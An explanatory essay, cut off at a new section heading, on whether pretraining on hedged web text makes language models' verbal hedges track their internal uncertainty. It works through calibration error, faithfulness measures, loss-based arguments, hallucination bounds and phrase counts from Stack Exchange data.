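# Does pretraining on hedged text make a language model calibrated, or only make it hedge?

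## What separates calibrated hedging from a hedging style?

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building one, adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually follow in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied models pretrained on 850 billion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training then uses instructions, human preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

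Pretraining text is full of hedges, words or phrases such as "perhaps" or "I think" that weaken a writer's commitment to a claim. It also contains boosters, such as "certainly", which strengthen that commitment. Linguists call both epistemic markers, a term that also covers mentions of a source. A model that learns to predict such text learns to produce hedges and boosters, but it is much less clear whether it learns to produce them at the right moments.

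Faithful hedging matches the model's own internal probability, whereas a hedging style follows topic, genre or tone and carries no information about the model's uncertainty. Suppose two models answer the same hundred factual questions, and each puts "I think" in front of forty answers. The first does this on exactly the forty questions where its answer would often change if someone asked again. The second hedges on forty questions regardless of how stable its answers are, perhaps because those questions are about medicine and its training text hedged a lot about medicine. Someone reading a single answer can't tell the models apart, but only the first model's "I think" indicates that the answer is unstable.

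### Internal probability

Internal probability is the confidence a researcher measures from the model itself, while verbalized confidence is the confidence the model's output expresses, as a number or in words. Here, "unsure" means only that a model's internal probability is low.

A model's probability for an answer is simplest to measure with multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues illustrate their format with a question about the first US president and the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The letter is a single token that stands for the whole answer, so the probability of "B" is the model's probability for Washington.

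Open questions have no such token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model asked for the capital of France might output "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, and "Lyon" had the remaining 0.05, no single output would have more than 0.5, although the model would put 0.95 on Paris. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect with "computer" and "PC", two strings for one concept that take probability from each other. In a summary of their 2022 paper *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans note that a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the string "vaccine".

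The remedy is to add up the wordings. If $B_x(z)$ is the meaning of an output $z$ to a question $x$, the probability of meaning $k$ is

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x).$$

Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so researchers estimate the sum of the wordings' probabilities by sampling. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to one question, use a second model to reduce each to a short standard form, and take the share of answers in the largest matching group as the confidence. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also computes uncertainty over meanings.

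Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, start instead from one answer $A$. They draw $k=20$ further answers and count how many contradict it:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A)=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A\text{ contradicts }A_i].$$

Counting contradictions between samples is more lenient than requiring them to have the same meaning. If half the samples give Barack Obama's birthplace as "Honolulu, Hawaii" and half as "Hawaii", grouping by meaning splits them and yields low confidence, while counting contradictions yields full confidence. The second result seems right here, since the samples differ only in how much detail they include.

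Another approach shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it assigns to that answer being true, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). They found that models tend to accept their own samples as true, and that their judgement improves when the prompt also includes many alternative samples. P(True) can differ from sample agreement because it estimates whether the answer is true, not whether the model would give it again.

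"I think it's Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer, so both count toward the probability a model assigns to Paris. Yona and colleagues likewise rightly count "I think he was born in 1961" as agreeing with "1961". The probability of a claim therefore doesn't determine the probability that the model will hedge it. A model could assign Paris a probability of 0.95 and still begin most of its Paris sentences with "I think".

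Next-token probabilities can also mislead as a measure of a model's uncertainty, because they mix missing knowledge with variety in the text. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two openings about a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the next word is largely fixed, so a model that spreads its probability there lacks a piece of knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are good, so even an infinitely large model with infinite data would spread its probability. The missing knowledge is usually called epistemic uncertainty and the variety in the text aleatoric uncertainty, though Yona and colleagues use the two labels the other way round.

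Ahdritz and colleagues sort real tokens into these classes by running the same text through a small model and a much larger one. Where the small model is uncertain and the large one is nearly certain, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. This is a rough proxy, because the large model also has gaps in its knowledge. The distinction matters for hedging because a good reply can usually start in several ways, such as with "I", "It" or "Paris". The way a model divides its probability among these openings may reflect only how such replies tend to begin.

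### Calibration and faithfulness

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that carry 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence, and let group $m$ hold $n_m$ answers with average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$ and accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$. Then

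$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. How answers are grouped is a matter of convention. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) has a version of the formula with ten bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues divided the confidence scale into equal intervals in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of answers in each bin.

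The formula applies to any kind of confidence, and much confusion arises because people don't specify which kind they mean. A base model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence it expresses in words is poorly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues trace the calibration of the internal probabilities to the training objective.

A model can be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, even if its confidence scores are useless for identifying wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence scores lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

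Faithfulness compares the wording with the model and leaves the world out. For a response $R$ to a question $Q$, containing a set of assertions $\mathcal{A}(R)$, the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues defines it as

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(R;Q)=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{A}(R)}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A)-\mathrm{conf}(A)\bigr|.$$

Here $\mathrm{conf}(A)$ is the internal probability from repeated sampling, and $\mathrm{dec}(A)$ is decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the assertion based only on the response's wording. If a model outputs "I think he was born in 1961", a reader takes that as 0.6, and 18 of 20 further samples agree with 1961, then the internal probability is 0.9, the gap is 0.3 and the faithfulness is 0.7. Needless hedging and missing hedges both lower the score. The name is not standard. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues,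 2026) uses "faithfulness" for the fit between expressed confidence and whether the answer is correct.

Decisiveness is the weak point of this definition because it depends on a reader's judgment. Yona and colleagues use a language model as the reader and find that its scores broadly agree with human survey data. But people disagree widely with one another. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

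Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoid the human reader. A model might use "perhaps" in an odd sense of its own and still use it consistently, in which case the word would carry information for anyone who had learned the code. They therefore compute, for each marker, the model's average internal probability over the sentences that contain it, and call the result marker internal confidence. (Even by this more generous test, current models separate their markers poorly.)

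A model can be faithful without being calibrated. Yona and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels and assigns them a high internal probability. If it states them without hedging, its wording matches its internal state. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers, each with an internal probability of 0.9 and wording that readers take to mean 0.9, but only 50 are right. Its faithfulness is 1, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4.

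If all hundred answers now begin with a hedge that readers take as 0.5, the ECE drops to 0, but faithfulness also drops, to 0.6, because the hedge no longer matches the internal probability. Imitation can also produce calibration without faithfulness. Lin and colleagues note that a model could be calibrated just by copying a calibrated person, without sharing that person's confidence in anything.

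### A hundred answers

We can now score the two models from the beginning exactly, using invented numbers. Of 100 answers, 60 have an internal probability of 0.9 and 40 have 0.5. Accuracy matches the internal probability in both groups, so 54 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 are right, 74 in all. Readers take a hedge to mean a 0.5 probability of being right and a plain answer to mean 0.9.

Model A hedges the 40 unsure answers. Its hedged answers have a confidence of 0.5, and half of them are right. Its plain answers have a confidence of 0.9, and nine in ten are right. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

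Model B hedges 40 answers at random. A typical draw contains 24 of the confident answers and 16 of the unsure ones, which gives an accuracy of (24 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.74 among the hedged answers. The other 60 have the same mixture, and so the same accuracy. The hedged group therefore sits 0.24 away from its stated 0.5, and the plain group 0.16 away from its stated 0.9:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_B=0.4\times0.24+0.6\times0.16=0.192.$$

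Both models hedge 40% of the time, and both have an average stated confidence of 0.74, which equals their accuracy. Counting hedges or comparing average stated confidence with average accuracy would therefore not distinguish them, and both would appear well calibrated. But B's hedges make its calibration worse, because its ECE is higher than the 0.16 it would have if it never hedged.

A third model, C, shows that ECE can also fail to detect a hedging style. It puts "probably" in front of every answer, which readers interpret as a probability of 0.74. The last two columns below give the average internal probability for hedged and plain answers, following Liu and Cohan's idea.

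| Model | Answers it hedges | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Mean faithfulness | Internal probability, hedged | Internal probability, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the 40 unsure ones | 0.74 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 40 at random | 0.74 | 0.192 | 0.808 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| C | all 100 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.808 | 0.74 | none |

C has the same ECE as A and the same faithfulness as B. Only A's internal probabilities differ between its hedged and plain answers, and that difference does not depend on how anyone interprets the hedge.

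Uniform hedging can also distort faithfulness scores. Raw faithfulness depends on how often a model happens to be confident, so Yona and colleagues also report a version that weights all levels of internal probability equally. They treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording ignores its internal probability, which is correct for a model that never hedges. But a model that expresses 0.5 confidence in every answer also ignores its internal probability, and it would score 0.75, because the average distance between 0.5 and numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.25. That is higher than 0.70, the best score in their 2024 tests. A rise on this measure after training on hedged text could therefore come from uniform hedging.

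### What hedged pretraining could do

Suppose developers pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on text with many hedges and one on text with few. Let $q$ be the probability a model internally assigns to an answer, $t$ the answer's topic, and $P(\text{hedge}\mid q,t)$ the chance that the model hedges the answer. Four outcomes are possible, and real models may well show a mixture of them.

Pretraining on hedged text may have no effect. Both models would then be equally likely to hedge at every $q$ and $t$, perhaps because the format of a quiz question elicits a bare answer regardless of the rest of the training text.

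The model may become more likely to hedge by about the same amount on every question, regardless of $q$. If its wording was overconfident before, this can improve its ECE a good deal, even though the added hedging gives no information about any particular answer.

The extra hedges may follow topic, so that the chance of one depends on $t$ but, within a topic, not on $q$. This outcome is the hardest to recognize, because topics differ in difficulty. Suppose 40 of the earlier hundred answers are about medicine, 28 of them unsure, and 60 are about geography, 12 of them unsure. A model that hedges every medical answer and no other has an ECE of 0.096, half that of model B. Its average internal probability is 0.62 for hedged answers and 0.82 for plain ones, so even the comparison that singled out model A shows a gap here. Yet within medicine, a reader can't use the hedges to tell unsure answers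 from sure ones, because every answer has one. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues worry about a similar shortcut, in which a model hedges whenever a question contains a rare name.

The hedges may instead follow the model's own uncertainty, in which case the chance of a hedge falls as $q$ rises, even among questions on one topic. The two possibilities are easiest to tell apart when people and models find different things hard. Lin and colleagues observe that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people on arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. If such a model copied human hedging, it would hedge on the security questions and answer the arithmetic without hedging. If its hedges followed its own uncertainty, it would do the reverse.

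## Why might predicting text calibrate a model's answers but not its hedges?

Pretraining lowers a single number, the cross-entropy loss. Take a prompt $x$ and the text that follows it in the training data, a string of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_N$. A model with adjustable weights $\theta$ gives each of these tokens a probability, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Bigr].$$

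The training loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

A model minimizes its average loss by matching the frequencies of the text. Suppose that after a passage about some treaty, 70% of writers give its year as 1848 and 30% as 1849. A model that gives 1848 the probability $p$ has an average loss of $-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$, which is 0.76 at $p=0.9$, 0.69 at $p=0.5$, and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at $p=0.7$. With any number of possible continuations, the average loss is the entropy of the text, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the text's. Minimizing the loss is therefore equivalent to minimizing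 this divergence, as Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Training pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text, even when the text is wrong. If the treaty dates from 1849 but 70% of passages say 1848, giving 1848 a probability of 0.7 still yields the lowest expected loss. A long passage also almost never occurs twice, so the model can't count what followed it. It has to treat similar passages alike, and its probabilities can match the text's frequencies only over groups of passages it can tell apart.

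### From tokens to meanings

Good next-token probabilities are enough to calibrate one-letter answers to multiple-choice questions, but the loss has no term for the meaning of an open-ended answer. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest how calibration over meanings can appear anyway.

Let $k^*$ be the meaning to which the model gives the most probability, $\pi_x(k^*)$, and let $y$ now be the reference answer in the data. The model is calibrated over meanings if

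$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{B_x(y)=k^*\}-\pi_x(k^*)\;\big|\;\pi_x(k^*)\bigr]=0.$$

This means that on questions where the leading answer has 70% of the probability, it matches the reference 70% of the time. The function $B$ sorts outputs into classes, and the definition works for any sorting, though sorting by meaning is the most useful.

Their argument begins with a model that fails this condition. Suppose the leading answer is right on only 60% of the questions where the model gives it a 70% probability. A simple correction on those questions is to multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This lowers the leading answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.6 without changing the relative probabilities of its wordings, and reduces the average loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove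 that a model is calibrated over a set of classes exactly when no correction of this kind can lower its loss.

The claim that real training finds such corrections rests on an assumption from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues, that pretraining leaves no improvement that the model could easily learn. A related result has been proved for small networks. If they can represent a family of corrections, then minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks yields a model that those corrections can't improve. The assumption is unproven for large language models, but it is fairly weak, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible overall.

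It remains to say which corrections are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start lowering the chance of a Paris-type answer before it has written one. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up in the leading class once a given candidate token is in place. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the correction multiplies that token's probability, before rescaling, by

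$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g,$$

where $e^{\tau}$ is 0.64 in the example. The opening "Lyon" rules out Paris, so $g=0$ and the token keeps its weight. "Paris" has $g=1$ and shrinks to 0.64 of its weight. "The" commits the model to nothing, so $g$ stays at 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. A model that can already estimate where its answer is heading needs only a small extra circuit to make the change. Their proof covers the size of this circuit, which is weaker than a proof that training would find it.

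The practical upshot is a condition that anyone can check without knowing the right answers. A base model should be calibrated over meanings if it can predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers it is about to give. Three predictions follow:

- Base models that answer immediately should be calibrated, however they phrase the answer.
- Reinforcement learning can break the calibration, because it replaces the cross-entropy loss with a reward, and the equivalence between calibration and low loss no longer applies.
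- Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, can also break it. On a hard problem the model can't tell what it will answer until it has done the work.

### What the measurements found

Kadavath and colleagues found part of this pattern in 2022, before anyone had an explanation for it. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated across the BIG-Bench collection of tasks, and even on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Giving good relative probabilities to specific answers did not ensure a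 good probability for "none of the above". This may be relevant to hedging, because a hedge, like "none of the above", is a comment on other answers.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how calibration changes during pretraining. They used Pythia, a suite of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved throughout training. They had the models predict the next token at random positions in ordinary text. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, calibration error fell early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can evidently be calibrated long before it is knowledgeable. All eight models finished with a calibration error below 0.1.

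On harder material, model size and training time mattered more. When predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, larger models were more accurate and better calibrated. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, every Pythia model did barely better than chance, but calibration error still fell with size because the larger models were less overconfident. The error rose again at the last checkpoint, perhaps from overfitting. The Pythia models are small by current standards, and in LLaMA, another model family that Zhu and colleagues examined, calibration did not improve consistently with size.

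In 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues ran much broader experiments that covered open questions. They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using school arithmetic, competition mathematics, trivia, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen for their difficulty. Each prompt contained five example answers, and the researchers drew 50 answers to each question. Base models that answered at once, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Among these models, accuracy had no visible relation to calibration. Earlier researchers found that calibration improved with model size on multiple-choice tests, but this does not seem to carry over to open questions.

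The results also matched the other predictions. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, most of them overconfident. Reasoning before answering hurt calibration in mathematics even without post-training. On the competition problems, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had a calibration error of 0.03 or less when it answered immediately and about 0.2 when it reasoned. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On school arithmetic, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

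A more direct test of the mechanism used an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a trained model. Nakkiran and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to give, straight after the question, the answers the model would have produced by itself. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the adapter did this well, and its calibration error was high where the adapter did badly, mostly in the reasoning condition. The explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is a correlation across fifteen points from one family of models on one dataset.

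All of these results concern internal probability, and Nakkiran and colleagues explicitly leave verbalized confidence, such as hedging, out of scope. They also expect calibration only on questions that resemble the training text. They name TruthfulQA as a likely exception because it covers misconceptions, where people's usual answer differs from the true one. Kadavath and colleagues got a good result on TruthfulQA, but they showed the model the answer options, so it's unclear whether the result would hold for open answers.

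### Calibrated models invent facts

A model can match the statistics of true text and still produce many false statements. Kalai and Vempala prove this for facts that no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn such a fact only if it appears in the training data.

Their bound uses an old statistical idea, the Good–Turing estimate: the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much of the next sample will be new. If half the lunch reports in the training data occur once, then about half of all future lunch reports will describe lunches the model has never met. A calibrated model has to give new lunches about that much probability. But it can't distinguish the real unseen lunches from the imaginary ones, and the imaginary ones are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of this probability goes to lunches that never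 happened. In the simplest version, with probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by the number of training documents $n$. If there are a million documents, $\widehat{MF}=0.5$, the model is perfectly calibrated and the third term is negligible, then at least 49% of the model's lunch reports would be made up.

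The theorem assumes training text without errors, at most one fact per document, no prompt, and unseen facts that are all about equally likely. Kalai and Vempala expect more hallucination with real data, which are messier. They do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable, because they see no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that recur in its data, as most book titles do, or facts that follow from rules, as sums do. A model can also hallucinate less than the theorem's lower bound if it is not calibrated, and they suggest that post-training roughly trades calibration for fewer hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as ordinary classification errors. Where a model can't separate false statements from facts, pretraining will lead it to produce false ones, and the usual tests then reward guessing over admitting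 uncertainty.

The training loss doesn't push even a calibrated model to mark its inventions as guesses, unless the people it imitates did so. People rarely hedge about what they had for lunch, so a model that imitates their reports well won't hedge either, even when it has made the lunch up. Kalai and Vempala note in a footnote that when a prompt has no true completion, a model is unlikely to stop and admit that it has no idea if its training data contain no such retractions.

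### The same loss applied to a hedge

Since $B$ can sort outputs in any way, let it separate answers with a hedge from answers without one. The argument about easy corrections still applies. Suppose a model can distinguish the contexts where authors hedge 30% of the time, but gives hedges a probability of 50% there. It could lower its loss by lowering that probability. So pretraining should calibrate the model's hedging too, in the sense that the model hedges about as often as authors do in similar contexts.

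Predicting text can calibrate a model's answers without calibrating its hedges, because the training text supplies a different kind of target for each. When the model predicts an answer, the next tokens are usually a correct answer, so matching the text comes close to matching the truth. When it predicts a hedge, the next token only records whether this author hedged here, which depended on what the author knew, the genre, and what readers expected. The model is trained to predict that choice, and no term in the loss refers to what the model itself knows. Kadavath and colleagues describe pretraining as a form of human imitation and acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what humans say. The two nearly coincide for most factual answers, but for hedges the model often has only what humans say to match.

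A model that hedges as often as the writers it was trained on may hedge least where it is wrong most often. Suppose only specialists write about an obscure subject, and they hedge 5% of their statements. The model was trained on little of their work, and 40% of its answers are right. Suppose also that a famous dispute fills thousands of pages, and writers on it hedge 60% of their statements out of caution or courtesy. The model was trained on so much of this writing that 85% of its answers are right. If it copies the writers' hedging rates, it will hedge about 5 of 100 answers on the obscure subject, though 60 are wrong, and about 60 of 100 on the dispute, though 15 are wrong.

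| | Obscure subject | Famous dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Authors hedge | 5% | 60% |
| Wrong answers from the model | 60 | 15 |
| Hedged answers from a perfect imitator | 5 | 60 |
| Added loss per statement if the model hedged as often as it errs | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The perfect imitator hedges least where it makes the most mistakes. If its hedges fall at random within each subject, 53 of its 65 hedged answers are right (82%), compared with 72 of its 135 plain answers (53%). A reader who trusted the plain answers more would be trusting the less accurate ones. If a hedge is read as 0.5 and a plain answer as 0.9, as in the earlier example of the hundred answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.35, compared with 0.275 if the model never hedged.

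More training would not help, because a model that hedged 60% of its statements on the obscure subject, in line with its error rate, would predict the specialists' text much worse (last row of the table). The same loss could still give the model calibrated internal probabilities, averaging 0.40 on the obscure subject and 0.85 on the dispute. Its answers would then be calibrated, but it would hedge more on the dispute, where it is usually right, than on the obscure subject, where it is usually wrong.

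### Where authors and models find the same things hard

In real text, unlike in the example, authors' caution and the model's ignorance may well coincide more often than not. Historians are cautious about a medieval battle that only one chronicle mentions, and the model has very few sentences about it to learn from. Where sources contradict each other, careful authors hedge, and the model's probability is split between the rival versions. If the same topics are hard for both authors and the model, a model that imitates human hedging will hedge roughly where it is itself unsure.

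The loss can even reward a model for using its own uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues sum up their theory as the claim that a model should match the true distribution on every feature that is easy to learn. A model's internal probability for its answer, $q$, could be such a feature, since their explanation already requires the model to have a good estimate of its own answers. If it is, then on topic $t$

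$$P_{\text{model}}(\text{hedge}\mid q,t)=P_{\text{text}}(\text{hedge}\mid q,t).$$

This extension to hedges is an inference from their theory, and their experiments did not test it. It implies that a model will hedge faithfully, hedging more as $q$ falls, if and only if human writers on the same topic hedge more as the model's $q$ falls. Suppose writers hedge 40% of the statements for which $q$ is 0.5 and 10% of those for which it is 0.9, and the two kinds are equally common. A model that ignores $q$ can do no better than give every statement a 25% chance of a hedge, for an average loss of 0.56. Using $q$ lowers the average loss to 0.50. Training would therefore favor using $q$ to predict hedges, even though no term in the loss measures the model's uncertainty.

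An experiment by Kadavath and colleagues gives a partial answer to how much difficulty is shared. They drew 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". To test whether it reflected the model's own knowledge or just the general difficulty of a question, they compared two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger collection of lower-quality web text.

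The two models got many of the same questions right and wrong, which suggests that difficulty was shared. The more informative cases are the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on its own successes and 0.409 on A's. Each model's estimates therefore carried some information about that particular model, but the difference was only about six points. Even with training aimed directly at self-knowledge, the estimates seem to have mostly reflected difficulty that both models shared.

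Two language models with overlapping training data are bound to be more alike than a model and a human author, so the experiment can't show that authors hedge where models fail. People also choose what to write about, which is a reason to expect less overlap between what authors and models find hard than the battle example suggests. Someone who has never heard of a genus of beetles doesn't publish a page of tentative remarks about it, so text on obscure subjects comes disproportionately from people who know them well, as in the example of the specialists. The shared-difficulty argument therefore looks strongest for text in which people face questions they didn't pick, such as interviews, and weakest for reference works and specialist writing. Some subjects are also hard for models but easy for people, or the reverse, as in Lin and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with human test-takers.

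Even a strong correlation might not lead the model to base its hedges on its own uncertainty. If the topic and genre, which are visible in the prompt, predict an author's hedge as well as $q$ does, using $q$ doesn't reduce the loss further, and the model may learn only that people hedge about medieval battles. Its hedges would then depend on the topic, like those of the earlier model that hedged every medical answer. Shared difficulty leads to faithful hedging only if $q$ predicts authors' hedges among statements on the same topic and in the same genre.

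### The author a model infers from its own answer

Another route to useful hedges doesn't depend on which subjects people find hard. Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models usually have no explicit way to distinguish their own tokens from someone else's. In pretraining, all the preceding text came from the training documents. A base model that has just written a shaky answer therefore predicts what whoever wrote that answer would write next, and a writer who gives shaky answers is probably ill-informed. If ill-informed writers hedge more, the model could hedge more after its own shaky answers.

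Suppose 80% of the authors who answer a certain question are well informed, give a wrong answer 5% of the time and hedge 10% of the time. The other 20% are ill-informed, give a wrong answer 60% of the time and hedge half the time. Before any answer appears, the chance of a hedge is 18%. If the model then writes an answer it can recognize as wrong, the probability that the author is ill-informed rises from 20% to 75%, and the chance that "I think" or "but I'm not sure" follows rises to 40%. After a right answer that chance is 14%, so imitation alone has produced hedges that help readers tell wrong answers from right ones.

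The inferred-author argument works only for slips, where sampling has produced an answer that the model would recognize as wrong on a second look. Suppose a model can't tell which of twenty years a minor composer was born in, gives each a probability of 5%, and samples 1843. A well-informed author would have written the true year, but the model rates 1843 as likely as any other year to be the true one. The answer is therefore no evidence of an ill-informed author, and it doesn't make a hedge more likely. The same goes for Kalai and Vempala's invented lunches, which the model can't tell from real ones. A hedge would be most useful in these cases of plain ignorance, but the argument gives no reason to expect one.

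Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models could distinguish their own right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree if the prompt contained examples of the task. Without examples, the models' P(True) scores were poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. The argument here depends on models being able to recognize their own mistakes, and the models of that period, at least, had only a weak form of that ability.

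Word order also complicates the argument. In "Lyon, I think" the model has already given its answer when it hedges, but in "I think it's Lyon" the hedge comes first and influences the answer. With the same invented authors, an opening hedge raises the probability of an ill-informed author to 56%, and a perfect imitator then gives a wrong answer 36% of the time, against 12% after a plain opening. The hedge is again informative, but because the model happened to begin in the voice of an unsure author and then answered as such an author would, not because it was uncertain about the question. It might have answered correctly had it begun differently.

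The author that a base model infers also depends on everything else in the prompt. Five confident answers in the style of an encyclopedia are strong evidence that the next answer will be confident too, and one dubious date may not outweigh them.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A positive correlation between hedges and errors would fit nearly all of these accounts, so it takes more specific comparisons to choose between them.

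The comparison of models A and B could be repeated with hedges in place of P(IK). Researchers would pretrain two base models on text with the same hedging habits but different facts, then count each model's hedges on questions that only one of them can answer. If both models hedge equally often on every question, they are imitating people's habits or reacting to the visible difficulty of the topic. If each hedges more on the questions that only the other can answer, its hedges depend on its own knowledge, and the strong form of the shared-difficulty argument holds. The hedging habits must be the same because, in ordinary web text, a model that has read more about a subject has also read more of how people write about it, and either could change how often it hedges.

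One way to test the inferred-author argument is to give the model the same question with a right answer in one run and a wrong one in another, then measure the probability of a hedge in the next few tokens. If the model only imitates how people hedge on a topic, the probability should be the same in both runs. If it hedges according to the kind of author it infers, a hedge should be more likely after the wrong answer, provided the model can recognize the error. This effect should be the same whether the wrong answer came from the model or from a stranger, but weaker if an introduction presents the writer as an expert.

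Hedges that come before the answer provide the strictest test, because the model has not yet written anything that would suggest an ill-informed author. If these hedges became more frequent as $q$ fell, even among questions on the same topic that people hedge equally often, then neither copying how often people hedge on that topic nor inferring an ill-informed author would explain the increase.

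## What do hedges in web text signal?

If a model imitates the hedging in its training text, its hedges will mean whatever the writers' hedges meant. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), one of the few direct studies of this in pretraining data, counts twelve phrases in the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. The counts come from the part of the Pile taken from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The paper reports that expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" occur 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Expressions of uncertainty such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occur 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. On these figures, people sound less certain when answering questions than when asking them.

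The full counts are less tidy. The reported figures are totals for seven boosters and five hedges, and a single phrase dominates each total.

| Phrase | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| "I'm sure" | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| "It must be" | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| All seven boosters | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| Boosters without "I know" | 34.4 | 34.7 |
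| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| "It could be" | 12.3 | 28.3 |
| "Maybe it's" | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| All five hedges | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| Hedges without "I think" | 60.1 | 133.5 |

When "I know" is excluded, boosters are equally common in questions and answers. "I know" is also a doubtful booster. Someone who writes "I know how to sort a list, but..." is saying which part they have already worked out, and a simple text search would probably also count "How do I know whether..." as a booster.

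The result for hedges is more robust, since they remain twice as common in answers even when "I think" is excluded. But these rates are per million words, so answers could contain more hedges simply because they make more claims per word. Much of a question may describe a problem, while an answer says what is wrong and how to fix it.

### What people use the phrases for

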